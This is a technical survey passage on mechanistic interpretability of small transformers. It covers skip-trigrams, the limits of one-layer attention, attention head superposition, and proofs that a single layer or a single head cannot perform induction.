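The model predicts "alph" after "R" because its weights link the earlier token " Ralph" to both fragments, and they have to store this link separately for each name. The result looks like induction to a reader, who sees "alph" follow R a second time. But the earlier text contains the name only as the single token " Ralph", which has its own embedding, so a search for a previous occurrence of the token "R" would find nothing to repeat. Elhage and colleagues accordingly describe this as a very special case in which a one-layer model can mimic an induction head.

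The case also requires a broader definition of copying, because the relevant OV entry pairs " Ralph" with "alph" and so lies off the diagonal. A measure based only on how much each token raises its own logit would miss it.

A one-layer model cannot copy a word as a unit if the tokenizer has split it, because the model would first have to put the pieces together. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two sets of heads working in parallel in large language models. Token-level induction heads copy text token by token, while concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. The project's website gives the example of "cardinals", which the tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals", and proposes that a head copying the word's meaning should carry information about both tokens. In a one-layer model, the vector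 at the position of "inals" contains the embedding of "inals" and nothing about "card", so a head that attends there can pass on only the fragment.

### Skip-trigrams

Copying is a special case of what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, a sequence "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the probability of the next token C. In copying, C is the same token as A. The QK circuit determines how much B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how attending to A changes the probability of C.

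Heads also store skip-trigrams that don't copy an earlier token. With "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token, one model makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) looked for similar patterns, skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, in the weights of a single-layer model trained on simple children's stories. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon as the current token. These weights measure the contribution of a bilinear MLP layer, which the 2021 models lack. The layer combines the current token with a source token that has passed through the head's OV matrix.

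A head's largest skip-trigrams are fairly easy to sort by hand into copying and other patterns. But a list of skip-trigrams may not describe everything a one-layer model does, because the attention each source token receives depends on the other source tokens.

### The cost of storing a pattern in two parts

A full table of skip-trigrams would have one entry for every combination of three tokens. With 50,000 tokens that is 125 trillion entries, and no head stores anything of the kind. It stores one table for A and B and another for A and C, and the change to the logit of C is approximately a product:

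f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C)

Here f₁ is the attention from B to A, and f₂ is the OV entry for A and C. The formula has no term that relates B to C directly.

Elhage and colleagues show the consequence with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", where "keep" is the source token. Suppose "in" puts 0.6 of its attention on "keep" and "at" puts 0.3 there, while the OV column for "keep" has 4 for "mind" and 5 for "bay". The head then changes the logits as follows.

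| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| at | 0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The head supports both correct phrases, but it also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". After "in", it raises "bay" more than "mind". Choosing other numbers cannot solve this, because in any such table the product of the two correct entries equals the product of the two wrong ones, here 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.0 × 1.2 = 3.6. If attention is never negative and both correct entries are positive, the wrong ones must be positive too.

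Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted combinations bugs, though they think the arrangement probably helps the model overall. Their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but they report that such combinations are very common in the weights. They did not measure how much the bugs increase the model's loss.

The bugs may well do little damage here, because the direct path also relates B to C, and "bay" is rare after "in". Suppose the direct path alone gives "mind" 0.5% and "bay" 0.01% after "in". Adding the head's contributions from the table raises "mind" to 5.2% and "bay" to 0.19%, so "mind" is still 27 times as likely as "bay", down from 50 times. The bugs should do more damage where the direct path doesn't help in this way, for example where both continuations are common after both current tokens.

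Adding heads can also fix the problem. One head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", while another could attend to it only from "at" and raise "bay". Their sum would support the two correct phrases and neither of the wrong ones. Alternatively, the second head can correct the first. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an earlier toy model in which the second head writes the negative of the first head's contribution whenever the first has attended to the wrong source token. But a layer has only about a dozen heads, and each has to handle tens of thousands of source tokens.

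### Three-way attention

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, propose changing the layer. They analyse the bug by looking at what training can adjust in an ordinary head. To make "mind" more likely after "keep … in", training can increase the attention from "in" to "keep", but this also makes "bay" more likely. Training can instead shift the OV output of "keep" towards "mind", but this weakens "keep … at bay".

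Their alternative, HyperAttention, scores groups of tokens. In its third-order form, the layer considers the current token together with two positions j and k:

output at i = Σ_{j ≤ k} f(t_i, t_j, t_k) w(t_j, t_k)

An ordinary head has f(t_i, t_j) and w(t_j) in the corresponding places. The important difference for the bug is that w now depends on two tokens. Position k can be the current token's position, so the pair "keep" and "in" can have an output vector that raises "mind", and the pair "keep" and "at" can have a separate one that raises "bay". Ustaomeroglu and Qu prove that a simplified version without the softmax can represent any function of this form exactly if the embedding has as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. For practical use, they replace the full three-way table with a low-rank approximation, much as an ordinary head does with its own tables.

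The extra flexibility requires much more computation, because the number of scores grows with the cube of the text's length instead of its square. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in the 2021 models, each head computes up to 8.6 billion scores instead of 4.2 million. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest approximations that avoid this cubic growth, adapted from existing work on more efficient attention. Without these approximations, adding a second ordinary head separates "in mind" from "at bay" with far less computation, since it only doubles the number of scores.

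## Is a one-layer model only a table of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues claimed that a one-layer attention-only transformer can be understood as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. The direct path supplies the bigrams and the heads supply the skip-trigrams. They compared this to understanding a giant linear regression by reading its weights. On the simplest interpretation of the claim, one could predict the model's output by looking up a fixed adjustment for each earlier token and adding the adjustments.

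Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that the claim is mathematically false. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, one earlier token can change the effect of another, which can't happen in a sum of fixed adjustments. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the source tokens, but did not develop the point.

### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

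Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads three letters and predicts the fourth. If the texts are equally common, the bigram table gives T and F 50% each, because the current token is always Q. Knowing one more letter doesn't help, because A, B, C and D each appear in one text that ends in T and one that ends in F. Only the first two letters together determine the answer, which is T for A with C or B with D, and F otherwise. This is the exclusive or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a problem a linear model cannot learn.

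Suppose a sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams could solve it. Let b be the amount by which the direct path favours T over F after Q, u the contribution of the first letter and v the contribution of the second. The four texts then require

b + u(A) + v(C) > 0

b + u(A) + v(D) < 0

b + u(B) + v(C) < 0

b + u(B) + v(D) > 0

Adding the first and last lines shows that 2b + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D) is positive. Adding the middle two shows that the same sum is negative, so no such numbers exist. The same holds if the contributions depend on position, because each letter occurs in only one position. A sum of this kind can do no better than give T and F 50% each, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

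Shlegeris's construction solves the task with two attention heads, one for texts that begin with A and one for texts that begin with B. For illustration, suppose the first head's attention scores from Q are 10 for B, 0 for C and D, and −10 for A and Q. Attending to C adds 4 to the logit of T, attending to D adds 4 to the logit of F, and attending to any other letter adds nothing. The second head swaps the scores of A and B, and the effects of C and D.

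| Text so far | First head attends to | Second head attends to | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | A | +4 for T |
| A D Q | D | A | +4 for F |
| B C Q | B | C | +4 for F |
| B D Q | B | D | +4 for T |

A lead of 4 logits gives the right letter a probability of 98%. Each head has an idle letter that, when present, takes nearly all of the head's attention, which switches the head off.

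The skip-trigram tables of this model would be misleading because they omit the role of the first letter, which determines whether "C … Q T" or "C … Q F" takes effect. The tables contain one of these patterns in each head, with equal attention scores and equal effects on the logits, so the two seem to cancel. They contain no pattern that starts with A or B, because those letters have empty columns in both OV circuits.

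The construction needs both heads. With one head, the lead of T over F is

b + (Σ_j w_j o_j) / (Σ_j w_j)

where w_j is the exponential of token j's attention score and o_j is how much full attention to j favours T. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into Σ_j w_j (o_j + b). That is a plain sum with one term per token, and the XOR argument rules it out. The same multiplication works for any pair of possible next tokens, so for a given current token, some sum of skip-trigrams always ranks the predictions in the same order as a single head does. Competition for attention within one head can change how confident the model is, but it takes at least two heads, each with its own denominator, to produce a ranking that no such sum can match.

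### Can the weights be understood without the data?

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, replied that he understood the example as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, which have a fixed tendency to bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, but the table of binding strengths is still correct. Similarly, the QK circuit gives how strongly each skip-trigram competes for attention. Olah acknowledged that he had not realised this competition could produce behaviour like XOR. He also said that the paper was meant to describe only the heads as independent of one another, not the skip-trigrams.

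The mathematics is largely settled. The QK and OV circuits, together with the direct path and the softmax, determine every output exactly, but a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths does not. Whether the 2021 claim is true depends on whether "an ensemble of skip-trigram models" refers to those components or to the list, and many readers took it to mean the list.

The larger disagreement was about what it takes to understand a weight. Shlegeris considered a parameter understandable if one can tell its role without looking at the other parameters or the data. The scores in his example fail that test, because a score of 0 for C produces nearly full attention after A and almost none after B. He also gave a more realistic case, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. Its skip-trigrams might be harmful in code, so the head could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing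 when it does. Someone who read only the noun patterns would not notice that they are switched off in every Python file.

Olah agreed that data are useful, and pointed out that even calling "keep … in bay" a bug requires knowing which phrases are correct English. But he wanted explanations that still hold on unfamiliar inputs, because that is where he most wants to know whether a model is safe. A list of which proteins block which others in practice is simpler than a table of binding strengths, but it may fail for an unusual combination. He described an early investigation of how language models do arithmetic, in which he looked only at arithmetic expressions and found clear patterns. The patterns did not hold on the full training data, where the same components were often mainly doing something else.

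Both arguments apply to one-layer models. The weights determine what the model would do with any text, including text that never occurs in training. But which skip-trigrams matter also depends on which tokens appear together, because a pattern with a high score has no effect if a token with a much higher score is always present alongside it. Olah suggested that a full account of the mechanism could be combined with a particular distribution of texts to produce a simpler account for those texts.

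### How far do trained models depart from the table?

The counterexample was built by hand, so it shows what one layer can represent but not what training produces. Shlegeris thought gradient descent would probably find the solution easily. For language models, he cited an informal investigation by participants in a research programme called REMIX, and said the model they studied was "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams. He gave no figures, so this is weak evidence about how much that description misses.

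Simpler departures from the table than XOR should also be common. For example, a second copy of the source token adds as much as the first in a sum of skip-trigrams, but in a head its effect depends on how the token's attention score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention between copies of one token and a default token at the start of the text. If the token's score is 10 higher than the default's, one copy already gets more than 99.99% of the attention, and a second adds practically nothing. If its score is 5 lower, one copy gets 0.67% and two get 1.33%, so the effect roughly doubles. The same OV entry can therefore make the output reflect either whether a token has appeared or how many times it has appeared, depending on the attention scores.

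*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* provides clearer evidence that models learn to use competition in training. Its one-layer model reads a sequence that contains two "signal" tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and ends in 0. The model must predict an output that depends on which of the ten possible unordered pairs the signal tokens form. A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head learned a strict order of preference and attended to the highest-ranked signal token present. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the other.

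The order carries information about tokens to which the head does not attend. Take a sequence with 3 and 4 as its signal tokens:

1. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if there had been one, so it raises the outputs for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4, but not for 3 with 2.
2. The second head attends to 4. That rules out a 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4.
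3. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets a boost from both heads, so the model predicts it.

The model could have used a simpler method, in which a single head attends equally to all signal tokens and each token raises the score of every pair that contains it. The correct pair then gets two boosts, with a small correction for repeated tokens. This method requires only ordinary skip-trigrams and a head with at least four dimensions. Two-head models with enough dimensions for it still learned the competitive method. So a trained model may use competition even on a task that skip-trigrams could handle, but this small artificial task is weak evidence of how often that happens in language models.

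### Skip-trigrams shared between heads

Competition also makes it harder to assign a pattern to one head. The earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" showed that a single head cannot store two such phrases without supporting the wrong combinations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan gave small one-layer models more of these incompatible skip-trigrams to learn than the models had heads. The training data consisted of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads, which the researchers called attention head superposition, by analogy with MLP layers that represent more features than they have neurons. They warned that studying a single head in isolation can be misleading.

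Two months later, they had doubts about the name. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an algorithm that lets two heads represent a large number of these skip-trigrams at zero loss. For example, the patterns to learn could be "0 … 1 4" and "0 … 2 5".

- The first head always attends to the current token. It raises 4 after 1 and 5 after 2, whether or not there is a 0 in the text.
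- The second head attends to 0 if there is one and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

With ten possible tokens and a boost of 6 logits, the model gives 4 a probability of 98% after "0 … 1". Without the 0, the two heads' contributions cancel and 4 gets 10%, like every other token. The model behaves exactly as if it had stored the skip-trigram "0 … 1 4", but the OV column for 0 contains only zeros in both heads. The 0 only stops the second head from cancelling a bigram. In a language model with a trainable direct path, that path could produce the bigram instead of the first head.

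Trained models were less tidy, with each head handling a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, the algorithm made the researchers less certain that superposition was the right description, because two heads that implement one conditional rule may not be storing more patterns than they have room for. A pattern spread across heads can also be a sign that nobody has yet worked out the algorithm.

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to the original idea. The researchers generated data from five artificial heads and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The model learned to mix the five into two, and the mixture had a regular geometry much like that of superposed features in MLP layers. This happened only when the OV circuits were sparse, meaning most of their entries were zero. The researchers gave the model the five attention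 patterns, so the experiment does not show how a model would learn such patterns from text.

Researchers have since looked for the effect in full-size models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) defines attention superposition using units that each attend between certain pairs of tokens, where one unit is spread over several heads and one head contains several units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a second model to reproduce the output of an attention layer using 100,000 features, each able to draw on any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the second model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. They considered this moderate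 evidence for attention superposition.

It may be possible to undo the sharing. *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified attention layer to reproduce the original layer's behaviour while penalising it for using many heads at once. On the artificial skip-trigram data, this assigned each pattern to a single modified head. When heads share patterns, a head may look like a copying head, or fail to look like one, because another head supplies the rest of the pattern. Olah expects the most important patterns to get a head mostly to themselves if a model has enough capacity, which would make copying one of the safer patterns to identify from individual heads in the 2021 models.

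### Choosing between two names

In October 2025, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* showed a one-layer model that uses copying for only part of its answer. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model has to choose the name that appeared once over the name that appeared twice.

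The experiment reduced the task to a fixed template of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker, after which the model predicts the other name. With six names, 60 sequences were possible. The models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers or layer normalisation. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the reported accuracy is for sequences the models had already seen.

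A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. The head attended about equally to the first two names, and its OV circuit raised the logit of whichever name it attended to, so it copied both without favouring the correct one. A model with two heads reached 100% accuracy. Its first head again copied the first two names equally, while the second head's output pointed mostly towards the correct name and away from the wrong one. If the first head adds 1 to both names' logits, and the second adds 1 to the correct name's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's, the total is 2 for the correct name and 0 for the wrong one. In the actual model, the second head also raised both names' logits to some extent.

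The paper reports that the second head attends to the repeated name in third position and to the name that has appeared only once. In a single layer, the scores of the first two names depend only on those names and their positions, so for a given pair the ratio between their attention weights is the same whichever name comes third. The head therefore cannot shift its relative attention between them according to which one is repeated. The pattern could still appear in averages if the head gives some names higher scores than others. Suppose it scores John above Mary and scores names slightly higher in the third position. It then attends to the third position when John is there, and to the earlier John, the correct answer, when Mary is there. Averaged over all sequences, that would put half the attention on the third position and a quarter on each of the first two, which is close to the reported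 averages.

The paper presents the task as one that skip-grams cannot perform, similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument. This is true only if the skip-trigrams ignore position. If each name in the first two positions adds 1 to its own logit, and the name in the third position subtracts 1 from its own, the correct name totals 1 and every other name totals 0. One copying head cannot do this, because it applies the same OV circuit at every position with positive attention weights, but two heads can. The task therefore doesn't require the kind of interaction that XOR does.

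Without position vectors, a newly trained two-head model still reached about 70% accuracy. It must have used differences between individual names to do so. If it had treated all names alike, the repeated name would have had twice the effect of the other name in the prompt. The model would then have predicted the repeated name if its heads raised the logits of names in the prompt on balance, or an absent name if they lowered them.

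### Context without copying

If changing an earlier token changes the prediction, the model is not using only a bigram table, but this does not show that it is copying. The earlier token may be part of a skip-trigram such as "Israel … K nes", or it may indicate what kind of text this is. For example, a head that attends to "return" could raise the logits of all tokens common in program code. The logit of "return" would then rise after it had appeared, but so would the logits of many tokens that had not appeared.

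An earlier "Obama" might make "Obama" more likely after "Barack" without any copying. Suppose a head usually puts 90% of its attention on "Barack" itself and would, at full attention, lower the logit of "Obama" by 2. If an earlier "Obama" reduces the attention on "Barack" to 20%, the head lowers the logit by 0.4 instead of 1.8. This multiplies the odds of "Obama" by about 4, even if the head adds nothing when it attends to "Obama". Any other token with the same attention score would have raised "Obama" just as much.

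## Why is copying not induction, and can one layer do induction?

Induction heads and the copying heads of a one-layer model both raise the logit of the token they attend to, but they attend to different tokens. A copying head uses scores stored in the weights to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, whereas an induction head attends to the token that immediately followed the current token's previous occurrence in the text.

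### What counts as induction

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. For the current token t_i, let j be the largest earlier position with t_j = t_i. The correct output is t_{j+1}, or a special "no match" symbol if the current token has not occurred before. The definition does not refer to the training text. If someone swapped every "Barack" in the input for "mat" and every "Obama" for "seven", the correct outputs would change in the same way.

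This version of the task uses the most recent match. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version that predicts the token that has most often followed the current one, which is the token with the largest in-context bigram count. In its example string, "A C A B D A C D C A", both versions predict C after the last A. At the C just before it, the most recent match gives D, but the counts are tied because A followed the first earlier C and D followed the second.

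The table compares induction with a copying head whose scores reflect ordinary English. Each word is one token.

| Text so far | Token a copying head favours | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Obama spoke first. Then Barack | Obama | no match |
| Barack Obama spoke first. Then Barack | Obama | Obama |
| Barack Jensen met Michelle Obama. Then Barack | Obama | Jensen |
| mat seven Paris under mat | no clear favourite | seven |

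Copying works well in the first text, where induction doesn't help. The second text can't be used to tell copying from induction. In the third, copying repeats the wrong surname.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. Random tokens have no usual neighbours, so a copying head that picks plausible continuations would not favour the right one. Elhage and colleagues had already run a two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

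Induction also explains how a deeper model can repeat the invented name "Gigamuru", which the one-layer model failed to repeat in Quanta Magazine's example. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name into "Gig", "am" and "uru". At a second "Doctor", the model finds the most recent earlier "Doctor" and predicts the token that followed it, "Gig", without needing a weight that links the two. It then predicts "am" after "Gig" and "uru" after "am" in the same way. This works as long as none of these tokens has appeared elsewhere in between.

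### How two layers do it

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) divides induction into two parts, matching and copying. A single head can already copy. Matching is harder because the embedding of a source token contains no information about the token before it. A two-layer model adds that information first:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position j to position j − 1. It adds W_OV^prev W_E t_{j−1} to the residual stream at j, which now carries information about two tokens.
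2. A head in the second layer computes its key for position j from this sum. Its attention score therefore includes the term t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}, which compares the current token with the token before the source token.
3. If the matrix in the brackets has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high wherever those two tokens are the same. The head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit raises the logit of t_j, as in a copying head.

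Elhage and colleagues call step 2 K-composition, because one head's output enters another head's keys. For the text "A B C D A", with a start marker in front, the second layer has the following information.

| Source token | Preceding token, added by the first layer | Matches the current token A? |
|---|---|---|
| A | start marker | no |
| B | A | yes |
| C | B | no |
| D | C | no |
| A (current) | D | no |

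If a match adds 8 to a score and all other scores are 0, B receives 99.8% of the attention. In "A D C B A", the first layer instead adds the information about A at the position of D, and the same weights copy D.

When several matches have equal scores, a head of this kind divides its attention among them instead of picking the most recent one, so its output is closer to a count of in-context bigrams. Yang and colleagues add a small position-dependent bias to the scores to break such ties in favour of the latest match.

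Models that add position vectors to the residual stream can do induction by a second method. The first head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the second head attends to the position right after it. This also takes two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the first method in trained weights. Their attention-only model had two layers with one head each, and learned to look up a queried item's label in a list of item–label pairs. When they expressed the weights in terms of tokens and positions, each layer had a single dominant diagonal or subdiagonal. The first layer attended to the previous position, and the second attended to the position where the first had retrieved the matching item.

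Muşat and colleagues then analysed a simplified model that starts from zero weights and keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates. They proved that training it can change only 19 independent quantities. Three of these grew large: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label. Training only these three produced an induction head slightly sooner than training all 19, so the three are sufficient, at least on artificial data with such a regular structure.

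A one-layer model cannot carry out step 2 because its key at position j depends only on t_j and perhaps on j. B therefore has the same key whether A or C came before it. This rules out the mechanism above, but one layer might still solve the task another way.

### The same tokens in a different order

For a layer that ignores position, a short proof excludes every other way too. The path expansion gives the logit of a possible next token c as

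logit of c = (W_U W_E)(c, t_i) + Σ_h [Σ_j exp(s_h(t_i, t_j)) o_h(c, t_j)] / [Σ_j exp(s_h(t_i, t_j))]

where s_h is the attention score and o_h the OV entry for head h. Each sum over j has one term per source token, and the term depends only on which token it is, given the current token. Reordering the source tokens changes the order of addition and nothing else.

The texts "A B C D A" and "A D C B A" contain the same tokens in a different order, and both end in A. The model must therefore produce the same next-token logits for both, but induction requires it to predict B after the first and D after the second. More heads, wider vectors or higher precision make no difference. An MLP after the attention layer wouldn't help either, because it would receive the same vector in both cases. If the two texts are equally common, the model can do no better than give B and D a probability of 50% each.

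*Position Coupling* (2024) states this result for any one-layer transformer without position information, provided the last token, which supplies the query, stays the same. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that a second layer removes this limit, even without position vectors. Because each head attends only to the current and earlier tokens, the first layer's output at the second position depends on A and B in one text but on A and D in the other. The second layer therefore receives different information in the two texts from that position on.

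A layer without position information can do much better than chance by copying alone. Suppose B, C and D appear in random order between two As. A model that copies all three equally, and leaves out A, gives the right token a probability of one third. Its loss is 1.10 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. So a large rise in the right token's probability doesn't show that a layer is doing induction.

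### The theorem of 2024

The reordering proof does not apply to the 2021 models, whose attention scores depend on position. For example, a head that always attends to the second position would copy B from "A B C D A" and D from "A D C B A". This works only because the earlier A comes first in both sequences, whereas in the general task the match can be anywhere.

Sanford and colleagues proved a limit for this general case. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision solves the induction task for every sequence of length n, then

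h × m × p = Ω(n)

The symbol Ω means that the left side must be at least some fixed positive multiple of n once n is large. Queries, keys and values may depend on position in any way. The model may use any function to turn the final vector into a token, so the theorem covers models with an MLP after the attention layer. The proof works with only three symbols, 0, 1 and "?".

The proof shows that such a layer would let two people communicate with an impossibly short message.

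In the INDEX game, Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob has a number i* between 1 and k. Alice, who does not know i*, sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit f_{i*}. Her message needs at least k bits. With fewer, there would be fewer possible messages than strings of k bits, so two different strings would share a message. When i* is a position where those strings differ, Bob would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

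**The interleaved input.** Alice and Bob build a sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens:

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob sets e_{i*} to "?" and every other e_i to 0. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob has i* = 2, the sequence is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?". The last token is "?", and its only earlier occurrence is just before f_2, so induction outputs f_2, which is 0. In general, a layer that does induction outputs f_{i*}, the bit Bob needs, at the last position.

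**What Alice sends.** Bob cannot run the layer by himself because he does not have Alice's tokens. But each head only computes a weighted average of values, and the query is always that of "?" at the last position. Alice can therefore work out the scores and values of her own tokens without knowing i*. Let Z_A be the sum of the exponentials of her scores, and a the weighted average of her values. Let Z_B and b be the same quantities for all the other tokens, which Bob knows. The head's output is

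(Z_A a + Z_B b) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Alice sends Bob the m numbers in a and one more number, the logarithm of Z_A. Bob combines them with his own half, runs the rest of the model and reads off f_{i*}.

Sanford and colleagues show that rounding Alice's numbers to 3p bits of precision keeps the error in the head's output below 2^−p. Her message therefore takes roughly 3p(m + 1) bits per head, or 3hp(m + 1) in total. The message must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to n.

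The argument relies on Alice's part of each average not depending on Bob's number. This would no longer hold in a two-layer model, because the first layer could change the keys of Alice's tokens according to which of Bob's tokens came before them. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same game for a different task, in which a one-layer transformer reads the edges of a network and must find where a given node's only outgoing edge leads. For this task, the size of the layer has to grow with the number of edges.

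### What "exponentially larger" means

Sanford and colleagues describe the size a one-layer transformer needs as exponentially larger than the size sufficient for two layers. The one-layer bound is linear in the length of the text, n, and is exponential only relative to the two-layer size. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision proportional to log n, provided the vocabulary has no more than n tokens. Since n = 2^(log₂ n), a quantity that grows like n is exponential in one that grows like log n.

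Going from 2,048 tokens to about a million multiplies both n and the bound for one layer by 512. But log₂ n rises only from 11 to 20, so the size sufficient for two layers less than doubles.

### Does the theorem explain why the 2021 models fail?

For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, hmp is 147,456, which is 72 times the 2021 models' maximum length of 2,048 tokens. By the count above, Alice could send about 443,000 bits through such a layer, so the theorem would rule out perfect induction only for texts longer than about 886,000 tokens.

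Two changes tighten the estimate. First, each head in the typical 2021 model passes on only 64 numbers, so Alice needs to send 65 per head instead of 769, which reduces her message to about 37,000 bits. Second, her tokens could come from the full vocabulary of 50,000 instead of being 0 or 1, so each would carry 15.6 bits. The 1,023 tokens she can place in a text of 2,047 would then require about 16,000 bits. This is less than 37,000, so even the tighter estimate does not rule out induction at the lengths these models process. It would do so only for texts longer than roughly 4,800 tokens.

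The theorem also concerns layers that answer correctly on every sequence. It does not establish how often a smaller layer would be wrong, and most text is much more predictable than a string of arbitrary bits. So the theorem alone does not explain why the 2021 models lack induction heads.

The real limit may well be much tighter, because the theorem lets Bob decode the result with any function, while an attention-only model has only its unembedding matrix. A layer that satisfies the bound could in principle encode a thousand answers in its averages and still be unable to extract the right one. Training is a separate obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite the finding of Bietti and colleagues that one-layer transformers were difficult to train on an induction task.

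### One wide head or two narrow ones

The 2024 theorem does not rule out a single head doing induction if its vectors are wide enough and its numbers precise enough, since only the product of the three quantities has to grow. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues proved in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (ICLR 2026) that one head fails on a related task at any width and any precision.

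They call it the endpoint selection problem. The model reads two nodes joined by an arrow in a network, then a selector, 1 or 2, and finally the fixed token "#". It must output the first node if the selector is 1 and the second node if it is 2. Suppose the network has arrows in both directions between a and b:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| a b 1 # | a |
| a b 2 # | b |
| b a 1 # | b |
| b a 2 # | a |

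This is the XOR problem again, with the ordered pair and the selector in place of the first two letters. With a single head, the lead of a over b has the same sign as the sum of two terms, one that depends on the pair and one that depends on the selector, and no such sum fits all four rows. Tesfaye and colleagues extend this to any network with a cycle, meaning that following the arrows can lead back to the starting node. In networks without cycles, one head is enough if the embedding has one more dimension than there are nodes.

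Two heads solve the problem for every network, using only five dimensions and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. One head gives extra attention to the first position and the other to the second. Selector 2 receives almost no attention from the second head, so more of that head's attention goes to the second node, which is then favored. Selector 1 does the same for the first node.

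The impossibility proof assumes an attention-only layer without a direct path or layer normalisation, and counts the token with the highest logit as the model's answer. The experiments included both a direct path and layer normalisation, and gave similar results. With eight nodes and arrows both ways between every pair, the best one-head model answered 81 of 112 inputs correctly, against a theoretical maximum of 84 for one head. Two-head models solved such networks completely. Most one-head models with a small MLP added and a similar number of parameters did too, so the result depends on leaving the MLP out.

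Tesfaye and colleagues also apply their result to induction, but only to the two-hop version. In two-hop induction, the model finds what followed the current token last time, then finds what followed *that* token at an earlier occurrence. The input "a b 1 #" becomes

1 a 2 b # 1 #

The earlier "#" came before 1, and the earlier 1 came before a, so the answer is a. Ordinary one-hop induction would output 1. The proof does not directly apply to one-hop induction, because it requires the current token to stay the same while the selector changes. In the one-hop text "1 a 2 b 1", the selector is the current token, so a single head could attend to the second position when the current token is 1 and to the fourth when it is 2.

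A similar argument does exclude ordinary induction with one head if the place of the match varies instead. Take the two texts from the reordering proof and add two in which the earlier A is in third place:

| Text | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| A B C D A | B |
| A D C B A | D |
| C B A D A | D |
| C D A B A | B |

In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, a single head's lead of B over D has the same sign as a sum with one term per position, even if the scores and values depend on position. The first and last texts together have the same tokens in each position as the middle two, so the sums for each pair must add up to the same total. Induction requires one total to be positive and the other negative, so one head of any width fails on these five-token texts, with or without a direct path.

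Two heads can solve all four. The first attends to the second position and copies the token there, unless C is in the first position. In that case nearly all the attention goes to C, and the head adds nothing because the OV column for C is empty. The second head does the same with the third and fourth positions. If the match can be in any of k positions in texts of this form, k such heads are enough.

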